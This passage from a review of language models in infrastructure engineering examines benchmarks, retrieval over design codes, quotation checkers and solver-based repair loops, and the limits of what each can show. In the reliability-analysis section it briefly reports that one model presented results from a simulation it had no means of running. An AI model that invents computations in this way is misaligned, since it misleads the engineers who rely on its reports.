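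Mohammadzadeh and colleagues also had the models write tests for the code. A good test had to accept a correct program and reject programs with known mistakes. GPT-5 did best, with an average success rate of 73.8%, so models of that generation were not good enough to write the only test of a calculation, even at this introductory level.

### Reading and revising drawings

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models on real bridge and tunnel drawings. Of its 2,183 questions, 1,800 concern a single sheet and 383 require several sheets. Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, and the model must choose all the correct ones and no others. One question asks for the total weight of steel in three types of girder segment, which requires adding figures from three sheets and ignoring two similar-looking tables.

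GPT-6 Astra answered 93.3% of the single-sheet questions correctly and 95.3% of those that came with the relevant sheets. It scored 94.5% when it had to find the sheets itself in a set of about 30 pages. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% on single sheets, and four open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers, scored between 34% and 60%. An owner that chooses one of these open models to keep its drawings confidential should expect many more reading errors.

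Table lookups were the easiest questions for every model. This fits with the earlier result on design codes, since here the table was on the page. Astra did worst, at 87%, on questions about what a number covers, such as which bars a count includes. These errors are hard to notice because the number does appear on the drawing.

Revising a drawing is much harder. *DrafterBench* (2025) has 1,920 tasks of 12 types and records the operations that a model calls to make a revision. Zheng and colleagues compared the finished file with the one the designers had made. In 19 tasks, the model received one page as an editable file and had to produce a related page with new dimensions. In one case, an approach slab widened from 325 to 350 cm, so the number of reinforcing bars, their lengths and the totals had to change.

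Astra wrote 48% of the changed values correctly, left 18% at their old values, and got the remaining 34% wrong or omitted them. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 49% correctly. Both would have earned a higher overall page score by copying the original drawing without changes. In a task on the top of a bridge abutment, Astra gave one type of bar a length of 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm and left another bar unchanged, which made every total wrong.

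The 48% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 19 tasks. The scoring doesn't check structural strength, so some of the wrong values may be harmless and others dangerous. But the gap between reading drawings and revising them is too large to be chance, so a good score for answering questions about drawings doesn't justify letting the same model change them.

### Power, water and whole projects

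Real assignments combine all these skills. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built 85 tasks from electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering for *PLE*. In one electrical task, the model has to size switchboards and 32 circuits so that no cable carries too much current or loses too much voltage. In a drainage task, it has to correct a cost estimate against three plan sheets and a hydraulic report, then write a memo for an engineer to sign. The tasks come with an average of 61 files each, and the project folders can include superseded versions, as real ones do.

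Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 14 models, averaging 50.6% over three runs. For the 44 tasks that engineers wrote in full, the score is a weighted share of criteria met, so a memo can earn most of the marks and still contain a wrong total. The 50.6% is therefore not the share of tasks completed correctly. It also covers all four disciplines, so it can't serve as an error rate for power or water work alone.

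The score may understate how well the model would do on routine work. An AI pipeline developed the other 41 tasks from engineers' briefs, and it redesigned each one until a leading model no longer did well on it. Easier benchmarks leave less room to tell good models apart. Han and colleagues report that leading models already exceed 80% on the second level of EngiBench, a set of textbook-style problems.

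Scores in professional engineering software are also low. *EngiWorld* (2026) reports scores of 33.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol on simulation and 35.8 for Claude Opus 5 on building models. In every task type but one, failed runs took 1.7 to 4 times as many steps as successful ones. An owner could use run length as a simple warning sign and send unusually long runs to an engineer first, but short runs would still need the normal check.

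### Photographs and restored images

Benchmarks for damage photographs can be misleading if most of the photographs show the same defect. Duan, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The transformative roles of generative artificial intelligence in vision techniques* that most datasets consist largely of cracks, with few examples of corrosion or exposed reinforcement. If 90% of the photographs show cracks, a model that identifies 95% of the cracks but only half of the other defects would still score 90.5% overall.

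Some inspection teams also have poor photographs, because drones shake and the undersides of bridges are dark. Duan and colleagues review generative models that remove blur and noise or enlarge small images, and describe them as a way to make damage detection more precise. One common type trains two networks against each other, with one producing a sharp image from a poor one and the other trying to tell the result from a real sharp photograph. This training rewards detail that looks like real concrete, but the concrete in the photograph may not have that detail.

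Many different surfaces can produce the same low-resolution photograph. If each pixel covers 1 mm of concrete, a crack 0.3 mm wide appears only as a line of slightly darker pixels, and a thin stain can look the same. A model that enlarges the image four times produces pixels that cover 0.25 mm, but the camera recorded no detail at that scale, so the model fills it in from its training data. It may turn the stain into a crack, which could lead to an unnecessary repair, or smooth the crack away, which is worse because the crack could then be missed.

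Standard measures of image quality can miss such a change. A common one, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends on the mean squared error (MSE) across all pixels. For an image with brightness values from 0 to 255:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Suppose a model restores an image of concrete perfectly except that it erases the crack an inspector was looking for. The crack covered 0.1% of the pixels and was 100 levels darker than the concrete. The mean squared error is 0.001 × 100² = 10, so the PSNR is about 38 decibels, which people would normally regard as good.

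A proper test would start with sharp photographs of cracked and sound surfaces that an inspector has examined up close. The researchers would degrade the photographs, restore them with the model, and separately count the cracks it invented and erased. Unless an owner has such results for its own cameras and structures, its inspectors should measure cracks only on the original image or on the structure. They should also keep the original file and search it for damage, because the restored image would give them no reason to check for a crack the model had erased.

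### What a perfect score on a small test can hide

Suppose a model makes no mistakes on a test of n independent cases. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 44 test cases. At 95% confidence, 44 cases without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 6.6%, or one design in 15. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a failure, and below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

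These figures assume that the cases are independent, and engineering test cases often aren't. Researchers commonly take one frame and vary its span or load, so a model that handles one version will probably handle the rest. The 44 cases cover five types of structure. In the worst case, where all the cases of one type succeed or fail together, a result with no failures amounts to five observations and is compatible with a failure rate of 45%. Similarly, five attempts at each of 33 tasks give good evidence about those tasks, but less evidence about other tasks than 165 different tasks would.

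### Leaked questions, clean inputs and rare errors

A model may also do well because it has seen the answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three low-cost models on a public series of mathematical programming problems. Sometimes the models returned a fixed number without computing anything. That number matched the published answer 44.3% of the time on the first 100 problems, which are widely discussed online, but only 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onwards. Newer and stronger models also reproduce published material. On 24 to 30 of the 186 software tasks in *E2E-SWE* (2026), more than half of the code that Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote overlapped with the public original, although the overlap often did not make the program work.

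Neither study concerned infrastructure, but design codes and licensing exams are also published, so questions based on them could leak in the same way. One way to check whether models are answering from memory is to withhold the material a question is about. When Zheng and colleagues did this for 122 of their questions, the three GPT models' scores fell from 88–96% to about 12%, so memory explains little of their success at reading drawings. Han and colleagues plan to keep 56 of their 85 tasks private to prevent leaks.

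The clean inputs in *CivilCADBench* are probably a bigger problem for an asset owner. Its drawings are fresh prints from the designers' files, without scans or handwritten corrections. For an old bridge, the owner may have only a scan of a folded and annotated print. Image quality clearly affects some models' results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on single sheets rose from 50.8% to 60.4% when it also received each page as four enlarged parts. A bad scan could plausibly lower a score by as much as the enlargement raised it.

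An average also treats all errors alike, although a misspelled street name and a missing reinforcing bar have very different consequences. Take two hypothetical models. Model C is wrong 7% of the time, and each error costs £1,000 to put right. Model D is wrong only 2% of the time, but one in 20 of its errors leads to damage costing £1 million, while the rest cost £1,000. The expected cost per answer is

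C: 0.07 × £1,000 = £70

D: 0.019 × £1,000 + 0.001 × £1,000,000 = £1,019

D is more accurate but costs about 15 times as much. Its dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 answers, so a test of 100 random questions would miss it about 90% of the time. An owner would learn more by deciding in advance which mistakes could hurt someone, such as a missed hole in a girder or a weight limit that is too high, and testing many varied cases of each from its own records. The owner should report those failures separately from the average.

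## Experiments with answers drawn from codes and records

Many wrong answers about design codes come from models that weren't given the text. Retrieval supplies the text, but the search can miss the right passage, and the model can misuse a passage it receives. If the model has to name a clause and quote from it, a program can catch some of these errors.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a steel beam spans 7.2 m over a station concourse and carries a plaster ceiling. Its designer asks how far it may deflect under imposed load, the load from people and equipment. Clause 7.2 of an invented but realistic code reads:

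> Beams carrying brittle finishes shall not deflect more than span/360 under imposed load. Other beams shall not deflect more than span/200 under imposed load.

Plaster is brittle, so the limit is 7,200 / 360 = 20 mm. A model that used the second sentence would answer 36 mm.

The software first splits the code into passages. Luo and colleagues, whose structural design system draws on two Chinese codes, split them at headings. They then cut any passage longer than 400 characters at line breaks, with an overlap of 50 characters. If the deflection limits were in a long table, a cut like this could separate a row of limits from the column headings that explain it. Splitting can also separate the parts of a nested rule. *BifrostRAG* (2025) describes US construction safety rules with numbers such as 1926.500(a)(2)(i), and a passage that holds only item (i) lacks the text above it.

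*GEMS-RAG* (Azad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful system for the US manual on road signs, signals and markings. It keeps the manual's structure by storing each table or figure as one item and each paragraph with its section heading. *Table Comprehension in Building Codes using Vision Language Models and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead trains vision-language models to read the tables.

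Next the software indexes the passages. A word index gives more weight to rare words. In one common formula,

weight of a word = ln(N / (n + 1))

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a code of 5,000 passages, "brittle" might appear in 4 and get a weight of 6.9, while "beam" appears in 1,999 and gets 0.9. A vector index instead uses a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "sag" to "deflect", which a word index misses.

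Neither index reliably separates two editions of the same clause, because they share nearly all their words. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) attributes 8% of an engineering assistant's errors to outdated standards. That assistant ranks newer documents higher, but the newest edition isn't always the right one. An engineer assessing a 1960s bridge may need the code its designers used, and a contract may specify an earlier edition. Specifying the edition in the question is safer. In *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025), an agent has to identify the code version, floor area and building type before it runs a compliance tool.

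The search then returns the passages that best match the question. Azad and colleagues take the top 30 from a word search and the top 30 from a vector search, and merge the lists with a formula that rewards passages ranked well in both:

score = 1 / (k + rank by words) + 1 / (k + rank by vectors)

With k = 60, a common choice, a passage that ranks third in one ranking and fourth in the other scores 0.0315 and beats one that ranks first and twentieth, which scores 0.0289. The system also uses how closely each passage is linked to the sections or figures named in the question. Another model re-ranks the best candidates, and only six text passages go into the answer.

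An exception can easily fall outside those six. Suppose clause 9.4 of the invented code limits any member that supports a glass wall to 10 mm, and the concourse beam supports one. The designer didn't mention glass, so clause 9.4 might rank fortieth. The model would then quote clause 7.2 perfectly but give the wrong limit, 20 mm.

*Think Inside the Chunk* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which the software also fetches the paragraphs that a retrieved paragraph refers to. This helps only if clause 7.2 mentions clause 9.4. The tests covered a single UN vehicle regulation, and the same experts built the data and judged the results. Azad and colleagues' ranking could push an exception out of the top six, because it favours mandatory rules over options and exceptions in codes are often worded as permissions.

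### What a quotation check can catch

The model now returns its answer with a clause number and a short quotation, and a program looks up the clause in the stored code. If the clause doesn't exist, the program rejects the citation, as Azad and colleagues' system does for sections, figures and tables. If the clause exists, the program can search it for the quoted words. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025), which concerns computer code, adds a useful test that the cited lines must overlap the text the model received, so a citation to other text, perhaps recalled from training, fails.

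Exact matching is too strict to be the only test of whether a quotation is real. *GRACE* (2026) found that a model quoting Canadian statutes often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs. These quotations were legally valid, but a plain text search would have counted them as fabrications. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals matched their sources word for word. Some of the others failed only because the database stored quotation marks differently. A failed match is therefore a reason to check the source, and the share of failed matches should not be reported as a fabrication rate.

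Looser matching has its own dangers. The checker in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), built for clinical guidelines, ignores differences in capitals, spacing and dashes. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments appear in the source in the right order. It would accept this quotation from clause 7.2:

> Beams carrying brittle finishes shall not deflect more than … span/200 under imposed load.

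Both fragments are genuine, but the limit has risen from 20 mm to 36 mm. The checker also ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, a serious problem for engineering because most numbers are that short. If the model wrote "50 mm" between two ellipses, the checker would check the words on either side and skip the number. A checker for design codes should tolerate differences in spacing but require whole sentences and compare every number and unit.

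### Existence, support and application

An answer with a citation combines three claims that need different checks.

| Claim | In the beam example | Who or what can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The chosen edition has a clause 7.2 | A program, by looking it up |
| The source says this | Clause 7.2 limits beams with brittle finishes to span/360 | A program can confirm the quoted words; a reader has to confirm that they support the answer |
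| The source applies to this structure | The ceiling is plaster, the edition is the right one, and no other clause sets a stricter limit | An engineer, from the contract, the drawings and the structure |

Lawyers, like engineers, depend on exact sources. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed test of commercial legal research tools, found errors on 17 to 33% of queries even though the tools used retrieval. These figures predate current models and can't serve as an error rate for engineering, but they show that a tool that draws on a professional library can still be wrong often.

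Later legal work separates the checks. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sets out three in order: whether the case exists, whether the quotation is verbatim, and whether the court held what the writer claims. If the case doesn't exist, the later checks are unnecessary. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) instructs a checking model to reject a citation that merely concerns the same area of law. The engineering equivalent would be citing a clause on the deflection of timber beams to support a claim about steel beams.

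Software can help check whether sources support a statement. *VeriCite* (2025) uses a second model to predict whether the cited passages imply each statement, and discards statements that fail. This could remove the timber clause before an engineer sees it. However, the prediction may be wrong, and the second model's only evidence is the passages, so it cannot determine whether the ceiling is plaster or the beam supports a glass wall.

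### Tests on codes and manuals

Azad and colleagues tested their system on 150 questions about the traffic manual, including 30 that the manual doesn't answer, such as how many licensed engineers a road agency must employ. An answer earned full credit only if it was correct, complete and faithful to the manual, with the right citation. Claude Fable 5, the best of 12 models, earned full credit on 80% of the questions, including 29 of the 30 unanswerable ones but only 91 of the 120 answerable ones (76%).

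Most of the lost marks were for omitted definitions, exceptions, quantities, thresholds or citations, rather than wrong conclusions. In a design, a missing exception can be as dangerous as a wrong conclusion, as the glass wall shows. Checking quotations won't reveal the omission, because the quoted text is genuine.

The search scores don't reflect these omissions either. The top five passages included a relevant one for about 87% of the questions, but a single relevant passage counted as a success. One question requires calculating the lengths over which traffic must merge or shift at roadworks, given a 12-foot offset and a speed of 35 mph. One table has the formula, which gives 12 × 35² / 60 = 245 feet, and another has the fraction of that length for each type of taper. A search that found only one of the tables would still have counted as a success.

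The system earned full credit about 48 to 50 percentage points more often than the best of three other retrieval methods. GPT-5.6 graded the answers and helped build the questions, and people checked only its low-confidence grades. The paper recommends that a second expert review a sample. Grading errors probably can't explain an advantage this large, but the 76% could be off by several points.

Results for building codes are harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compared six search methods on 1,436 questions about Canada's national building code. Elasticsearch, a word-based search engine, did best, but scores for the top result ranged only from 0.81 to 0.845. The scores measure how closely the retrieved text resembles a reference passage, so an engineer can't tell from them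 how often the search found the right clause.

The questions probably favoured word searches as well, because a model wrote them from the code's passages, and 94% of the reference answers mostly reused the passage's words. An engineer with a problem on site may not know the code's wording. The researchers also excluded tables and figures, which are among the hardest parts of a code to retrieve.

Aqib and colleagues then gave several models the correct passage and scored their answers by word overlap with reference answers. The best was a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, which scored 0.648 out of 1 before extra training on the building code and 0.688 afterwards. Correct paraphrases lower the score, so 0.688 doesn't mean that 31% of the answers were wrong. A wrong number lowers it very little, so a 20-word answer that matches the reference except for one number scores 0.95. The researchers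 tested searching and answering separately, so their results can't show how often the two together would produce a correct answer.

*InfoTech Assistant* (Gadiraju, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports about 95% accuracy for a chatbot covering 41 bridge technologies, but this figure has the same problem. An answer counted as correct if its vector had a similarity of at least 0.85 to that of the expected answer, so an answer with the right vocabulary and a wrong measurement could pass. For an owner choosing a product, this 95% is less informative than the stricter 76% from the traffic manual.

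### Adding a second pass

In Joseph's system, the model checks its draft against the retrieved documents. It breaks the draft into claims, writes a question about each one and answers it from the documents. If its confidence in an answer is low, the software retrieves more documents and the model tries again. The final answer flags any claims that remain unverified.

Joseph measured the results with FActScore, which estimates the share of individual claims that a reference source supports. The combined system scored 71.4, compared with 60.8 for retrieval alone and 55.9 for a model that checked its draft from memory. That is a gain of about 17% over retrieval alone and 28% over the memory check, although Joseph reports 28% for both.

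Five mechanical engineers also judged a sample of 100 answers and gave the combined system 4.6 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.8 for the memory check. The paper gives no such rating for retrieval alone, which an owner would need for comparison when deciding whether to pay for the second pass. The models were from the Mistral 7B and Llama 2 generation, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

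A second pass seems worth trying for answers that an engineer will later check. It shouldn't replace that check, since by this measure more than a quarter of the claims remained unsupported. It also relies on the documents the search can find, so if the library lacks the right edition of the code, the model may confirm a superseded limit using an old edition.

### Turning inspection reports into data

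Asset owners also want to turn old inspection reports into databases to see how defects develop across many bridges. For *Improved Information Extraction from Bridge Inspection Reports using Fine-tuned Generative Pre-trained Transformers*, Omar and Moselhi collected 9,430 records from 2,255 reports on concrete bridges in Québec. GPT-3.5 assigned severity levels to five kinds of defect based on the inspectors' comments. Cracks narrower than 0.8 mm, for example, count as moderate.

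The researchers labelled 947 records by hand, used 285 to train the model further and tested it on the other 662. For spalling, where pieces of concrete have broken away, accuracy rose from 61.63% to 98.64%. Spalling has only one severity level, so the model only had to recognise whether the comment reported any, and the original score is poor for such a simple task. The reports were in French and the instructions in English, which may have contributed to the errors.

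A current model might do well without the extra training, but an owner would still need a few hundred labelled records of its own to find out. The necessary accuracy also depends on the size of the archive. Omar and Moselhi applied the trained model to the remaining 8,483 records. If it made errors there at the same rate as in the test, about 115 of the spalling entries would be wrong, and about 525 entries across all five defects. Missed defects are the most important errors to find, because a planner who searches the database for spalling will not see the bridges where the model missed it.

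The test also measured agreement with the inspector's comment, not with the condition of the concrete. If the inspector overlooked a hole, a perfect extraction would leave it out too. All the reports cover one set of bridges over five years, so some test comments may closely resemble the training comments. The error rate could be higher on another owner's reports.

In *Automatic bridge inspection database construction through hybrid information extraction*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues first use simple rules to identify defect tables by the number and titles of their columns. A small open model then converts the contents into database entries. The researchers trained it on examples labelled by Gemini, a larger model, and report that it extracted defects more precisely than Gemini did.

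Rules like these work as long as an inspection firm keeps the same report format. If the firm adds a column, the program may skip the table and leave all its defects out of the database. Owners can guard against this by comparing the number of defect rows in each report with the number in the database. They can also require every entry to include the inspector's words and a page number, so that a program can check for invented defects. To find defects that the model missed within a comment, someone has to read a random sample of the original reports, including reports with no defects in the database.

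## Experiments with calculation tools and code checkers

A program can confirm that a clause limits a beam's deflection, but checking whether the beam meets the limit takes a calculation. Several research groups leave that calculation to ordinary engineering software. An LLM turns a request into parameters or a script, a solver computes forces and deflections, and a rule program compares them with limits from the design code. If the design fails, the software returns the violations to the model as repair instructions, and the process repeats. These external checkers catch many designs that are too weak for the stated span and load, but they don't catch a wrong span or load.

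### One beam through the loop

Suppose an engineer wants a simply supported beam (resting on a support at each end) that spans 12 m and carries 25 kN/m. The LLM proposes a section 250 mm wide and 500 mm deep, in a material with a stiffness E of 30 GPa, which is typical of concrete. It returns these values in fixed fields so that the solver can read them directly.

For a beam this simple, the solver's result matches a textbook formula. If w is the load, L the span and I a measure of how well the section's shape resists bending, the deflection at the middle is

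deflection = 5wL⁴ / (384EI)

For a rectangle, I is the width times the cube of the depth, divided by 12, or 2.604 × 10⁹ mm⁴ here. In newtons and millimetres, and with uncracked concrete,

deflection = 5 × 25 × 12,000⁴ / (384 × 30,000 × 2.604 × 10⁹) ≈ 86 mm

The rule program limits deflection to L/250, the limit that Luo and colleagues use for such beams in their structural design system. The limit here is 48 mm, and the beam's deflection exceeds it by 80%. The model receives both numbers with an instruction to deepen the section or choose a stiffer material. Because I rises with the cube of the depth, the beam has to be about 1.22 times as deep. The model outputs a new depth of 610 mm, the solver calculates a deflection of 47.6 mm, and the design passes.

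The solver has to recompute the whole beam after each repair, because one repair can change more than one quantity. An extra 110 mm of concrete adds about 0.7 kN/m to the load. If the original 25 kN/m included the beam's own weight, the new load is 25.7 kN/m, the deflection is 48.9 mm, and the beam fails again.

Suppose the model misreads the span as 9 m. The original 500 mm beam then passes on the first attempt, so the loop makes no repairs.

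| Beam in the calculation | Deflection | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m span, 500 mm deep | 86 mm | 48 mm | Fails |
| 12 m span, 610 mm deep | 47.6 mm | 48 mm | Passes |
| 12 m span misread as 9 m, 500 mm deep | 27 mm | 36 mm | Passes wrongly |

The last calculation is correct for a 9 m beam, but the beam on site spans 12 m and would sag by 86 mm. The checker would not catch the wrong span because it only tests the result against the inputs.

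Passing the deflection check doesn't make the 610 mm beam safe either. The load would produce a bending stress of about 29 MPa, roughly ten times what ordinary concrete withstands in tension. The concrete would crack, steel bars would have to carry the tension, and the beam would lose stiffness. If it lost half its stiffness, it would deflect about 95 mm. A rule program that assumes uncracked concrete and tests only deflection would approve this beam every time.

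### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

Liu and colleagues measured how much a solver helps Llama-3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, calculate the support forces on eight types of beam. They moved the load along each beam in steps of 1 m and ran each position 500 times. When the model answered in text, its accuracy on simply supported beams averaged 94% for a short distributed load and 87% for a point load, but only 73% to 76% for two loads together. On a beam with an overhanging end, accuracy fell below 10% for some load positions. When the model wrote code for OpenSeesPy, an open-source finite-element package, accuracy exceeded 99% throughout.

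Much of the agent's accuracy came from its prompt, which contained a complete worked example and short examples of how to place loads. On three new beams, the agent was right in 99.6% to 100% of runs. Without the worked example it was never right, because the code was incomplete and failed to run. Without the short examples, accuracy fell to 3%, 30% and 62%, mostly because the code misplaced joints or loads. A program with a misplaced load can still print a plausible result, so an owner who changes the prompt or the model should repeat the tests, even if the new version runs without errors.

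The agent's few remaining mistakes were also easy to miss. In some runs it applied a load meant for 1 m of beam over 2 m, which doubled the total load from 10 to 20 kN. In others it added a support under the free end of an overhanging beam, which is more dangerous. If a 10 kN load hangs at the tip, 5 m beyond the last real support, the bending moment at that support is 50 kNm. With an invented support directly under the load, the calculated moment is zero, and a designer could make the beam far too weak.

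A solver also helps with problems that have no textbook formula. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the probability that a structural component fails when its loads and strength are uncertain. Agents running on small open models define the problem, choose a method and write the code, but only the solver produces the probability. On 20 test problems, the median error in the failure probability was 3.8%. When the main model answered directly, the median error was 76.6%, and 12 of the 20 answers were off by more than half. One of them presented results from a simulation that the model had no means of running, and its failure probability was almost nine times too high.

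This comparison probably overstates the solver's advantage, since the researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode for the direct answers and took a single answer to each problem. A current frontier model would likely do better. Even so, a direct answer gives an engineer no calculation to inspect or rerun.

### Checking the structural model before solving it

As structures get larger, the main difficulty is describing them to the solver correctly. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* describes agents that plan a building frame, place its joints and members, add the loads and write the solver's code. Simple programs check their work. After the planning step, one compares the numbers of bays and storeys in the plan with those extracted from the request. After the geometry step, another looks for duplicate joints, duplicate members, members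 that end where no joint exists, and joints that no member uses. If a check fails, the agents redo the step, up to five times.

The researchers tested the system on 20 frames, ten times each. It was right every time on 18 of them and nine times out of ten on the other two, an average of 99%. An earlier version, in which each agent waited for the one before it, averaged 91%. On two larger frames, the new system was right in 90% and 100% of runs. On the largest, which had ten bays and up to ten storeys, it was right in 80%, even with the checks.

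The system uses two LLMs, one for planning and geometry and one for loads and code. When the researchers ran the same agents on a single LLM, average accuracy was 90%, 79% or 69%, depending on the model. The choice of model therefore still mattered, even with program checks. In one faulty run, an agent added up storey heights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m and put the fifth floor at 18 m instead of 15 m. In another, the load on one girder, 60 kN in total, was missing.

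The checks cover the plan and the geometry but not the loads, so they could not have caught the missing 60 kN. A check on loads would be easy to add. If the request describes 15 girders that each carry 60 kN, the upward forces at the supports should total 900 kN. A total of 840 kN would reveal the omission, provided the program calculates the expected total from the request and not from the faulty structural model.

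### A repair loop on 44 structures

The structural design system of Luo and colleagues combines such checks with automatic repair. It has three layers of verification:

- The first tests the solver. Ten standard problems, two for each of five types of structure, have known answers from theory or from ANSYS, a commercial finite-element program. The solver has to come within 1% to 3% of them.
- The second tests the structural model. It must have joints, at least one restraint and correctly applied loads. The system then draws the structure and asks the user to confirm it.
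- The third compares the solver's results with code limits on deflection, stress and the slenderness of compressed truss members, among others. It lists each violation with the actual value, the limit and the size of the excess.

The list of violations drives the repair loop, which in simplified form is

violations = rules(solver(design))

new design = LLM(design, violations)

The loop stops when the list is empty or after ten repairs. A second loop then scores the design for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. If the score is low, the LLM proposes three variants, and the system analyses each and keeps the best. Fixed rules limit the variants so the model can't make an unsafe design cheaper by shrinking its members.

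The 44 test cases vary the dimensions, loads or materials of five kinds of structure. The researchers used DeepSeek V4 as the LLM and ran each case ten times with both loops and ten times without them.

| Structure | Cases | Runs that met the code, without the loops | With the loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilevers | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Beams over several supports | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
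| Trusses | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Three set-ups without the loops all scored 56.8%: a single prompt, one agent with every tool, and five specialised agents. Adding tools or agents made no difference until the system returned the violations as instructions. On a subset of nine cases, removing the code-repair step lowered compliance from 100% to 71.1%. Removing the retrieval of code clauses left it at 100%, so in this system the citations help an engineer trace a violation but don't improve the design.

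All six designs that failed with the loops were frames. The repair step can change the size of a member but not the layout, and some of the frames needed a different layout. The system marked these six designs as failed, listed the remaining violations and left the decision to the engineer. A checker should report failures this way, and doing so matters more for safety than another percentage point of compliance. The loops roughly double or triple the computation, but a design still took only about two minutes and cost less than one US cent.

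### What the 98.6% measures

The rule program that drives the repairs also checks whether the finished design complies. The 98.6% is therefore the share of runs that passed the loop's own checker, and a mistake in the checker would affect both the designs and the score. The rules also cover only part of a design code. A concrete frame has to resist shear, limit crack widths, survive a fire and have joints that a contractor can build, and the paper doesn't report testing any of these.

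Repeatedly repairing a design can make a gap in the rules more harmful. Suppose the layout is wrong, so that no change of section would make the design safe, and each unsafe version has a 2% chance of passing because of a gap. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An owner can guard against this by running the final design through a second checker that was not used in the repairs. Luo and colleagues leave a blind assessment by registered engineers to future work.

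The 440 runs are ten repeats of 44 cases, so they are weaker evidence than 440 different cases would be. The researchers set the model to always choose the most likely token, so without the loops each case gave the same score every time. With the loops, six runs failed, and these could all be from one case or from six different ones. Between 38 and 43 of the 44 cases therefore complied in every run, a reliability of 86% to 98%. The improvement is too large to be chance, because 19 cases failed without the loops and at least 13 of those always complied with them. But the cases are all variations on five simple types of structure, so they provide little evidence about a curved bridge or a damaged pier.

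Luo and colleagues attribute the compliance to the external checker rather than the LLM, partly because replacing DeepSeek V4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no detectable difference. That comparison used only five cases, with 15 runs of Claude, and both models complied every time. They call the evidence limited. In the frame experiments described above, where the researchers knew the right answers, accuracy ranged from 69% to 99% depending on the LLMs, despite identical checks. A checking loop can make almost any LLM's design comply with a given set of rules, but it can't correct a description of the wrong structure.

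The claim that the repair step supplied about 70% of the quality gain in initially non-compliant designs is also doubtful. The paper includes eight simply supported beams among the 23 cases in that group, although every simply supported beam complied without the loops. It also counts four beams over several supports as compliant from the start, although they failed. The score exaggerates the repair step's contribution too, because any violation caps it at 60 out of 100, so part of the gain comes from lifting the cap.

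The loops reduced material use by 5.8%, and the average of each design's lowest safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues interpret this as removing waste, which is reasonable if the inputs are right. But spare strength also protects against undetected errors. The 610 mm beam passes by less than 1%, so a load 1% higher than stated would put it over the limit. Owners who use automatic optimisation should set a minimum margin that reflects how well they know the loads and dimensions.

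### A clean run with the wrong method

All 20 of Jeon and colleagues' problems produced code that ran and returned a probability. For a bridge girder with related loads, the result was badly wrong. Engineers often express a failure probability p as a reliability index β, with higher values meaning greater safety:

β = −Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The system gave the girder an index of 3.03, or a failure probability of about 1 in 830. The reference solution gave 2.00, or about 1 in 43. The system therefore overstated the girder's safety, and the model's direct answer, without a solver, was closer to the reference.

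The solver did what the code specified, but the system had chosen an unsuitable method. The first-order method it used finds the most likely combination of values at which the girder fails. It then treats the boundary between safe and failed combinations as flat at that point. This is fast and often accurate, but the girder's boundary is strongly curved. A similar problem made an offshore platform's estimated failure probability about eight times too low.

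Choosing the method was the weakest step. The researchers trained a small model on 150 examples to do this, and it picked the reference category for 13 of the 20 problems, up from 8 before training. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few problems. The system asks the user to confirm the method, but a user who needs an LLM to choose it may not be able to judge the choice. The system also offers a more refined calculation after a first-order result. The researchers didn't test whether either step catches errors.

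For the girder, a second calculation would have exposed the mistake cheaply. Monte Carlo simulation draws random loads and strengths N times and counts the failures, so it doesn't assume a flat boundary. Its typical relative error is

√((1 − p) / (Np))

With p = 2.3% and 30,000 samples, the error is about 4%. Running these samples takes little time when the failure condition is a formula. The offshore platform's failure probability is about 9 in a billion, so the same precision would take about 75 billion samples, and engineers need more specialised methods. A sensible default is to run a simulation alongside the first-order method whenever the problem allows it, and send the case to a specialist if the two results disagree.

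### Testing an action on a network

Operators of power grids and water systems can test a proposed action in the same way, by simulating the whole network. Suppose two identical power lines share a flow of 180 MW, and each can carry 120 MW. An agent proposes switching one off for repair. The simulator moves the full 180 MW onto the other line, a rule program calculates that this is 50% over the line's rating, and the software blocks the action. A water company could simulate closing a valve and reject the plan if the pressure at a hospital fell too low.

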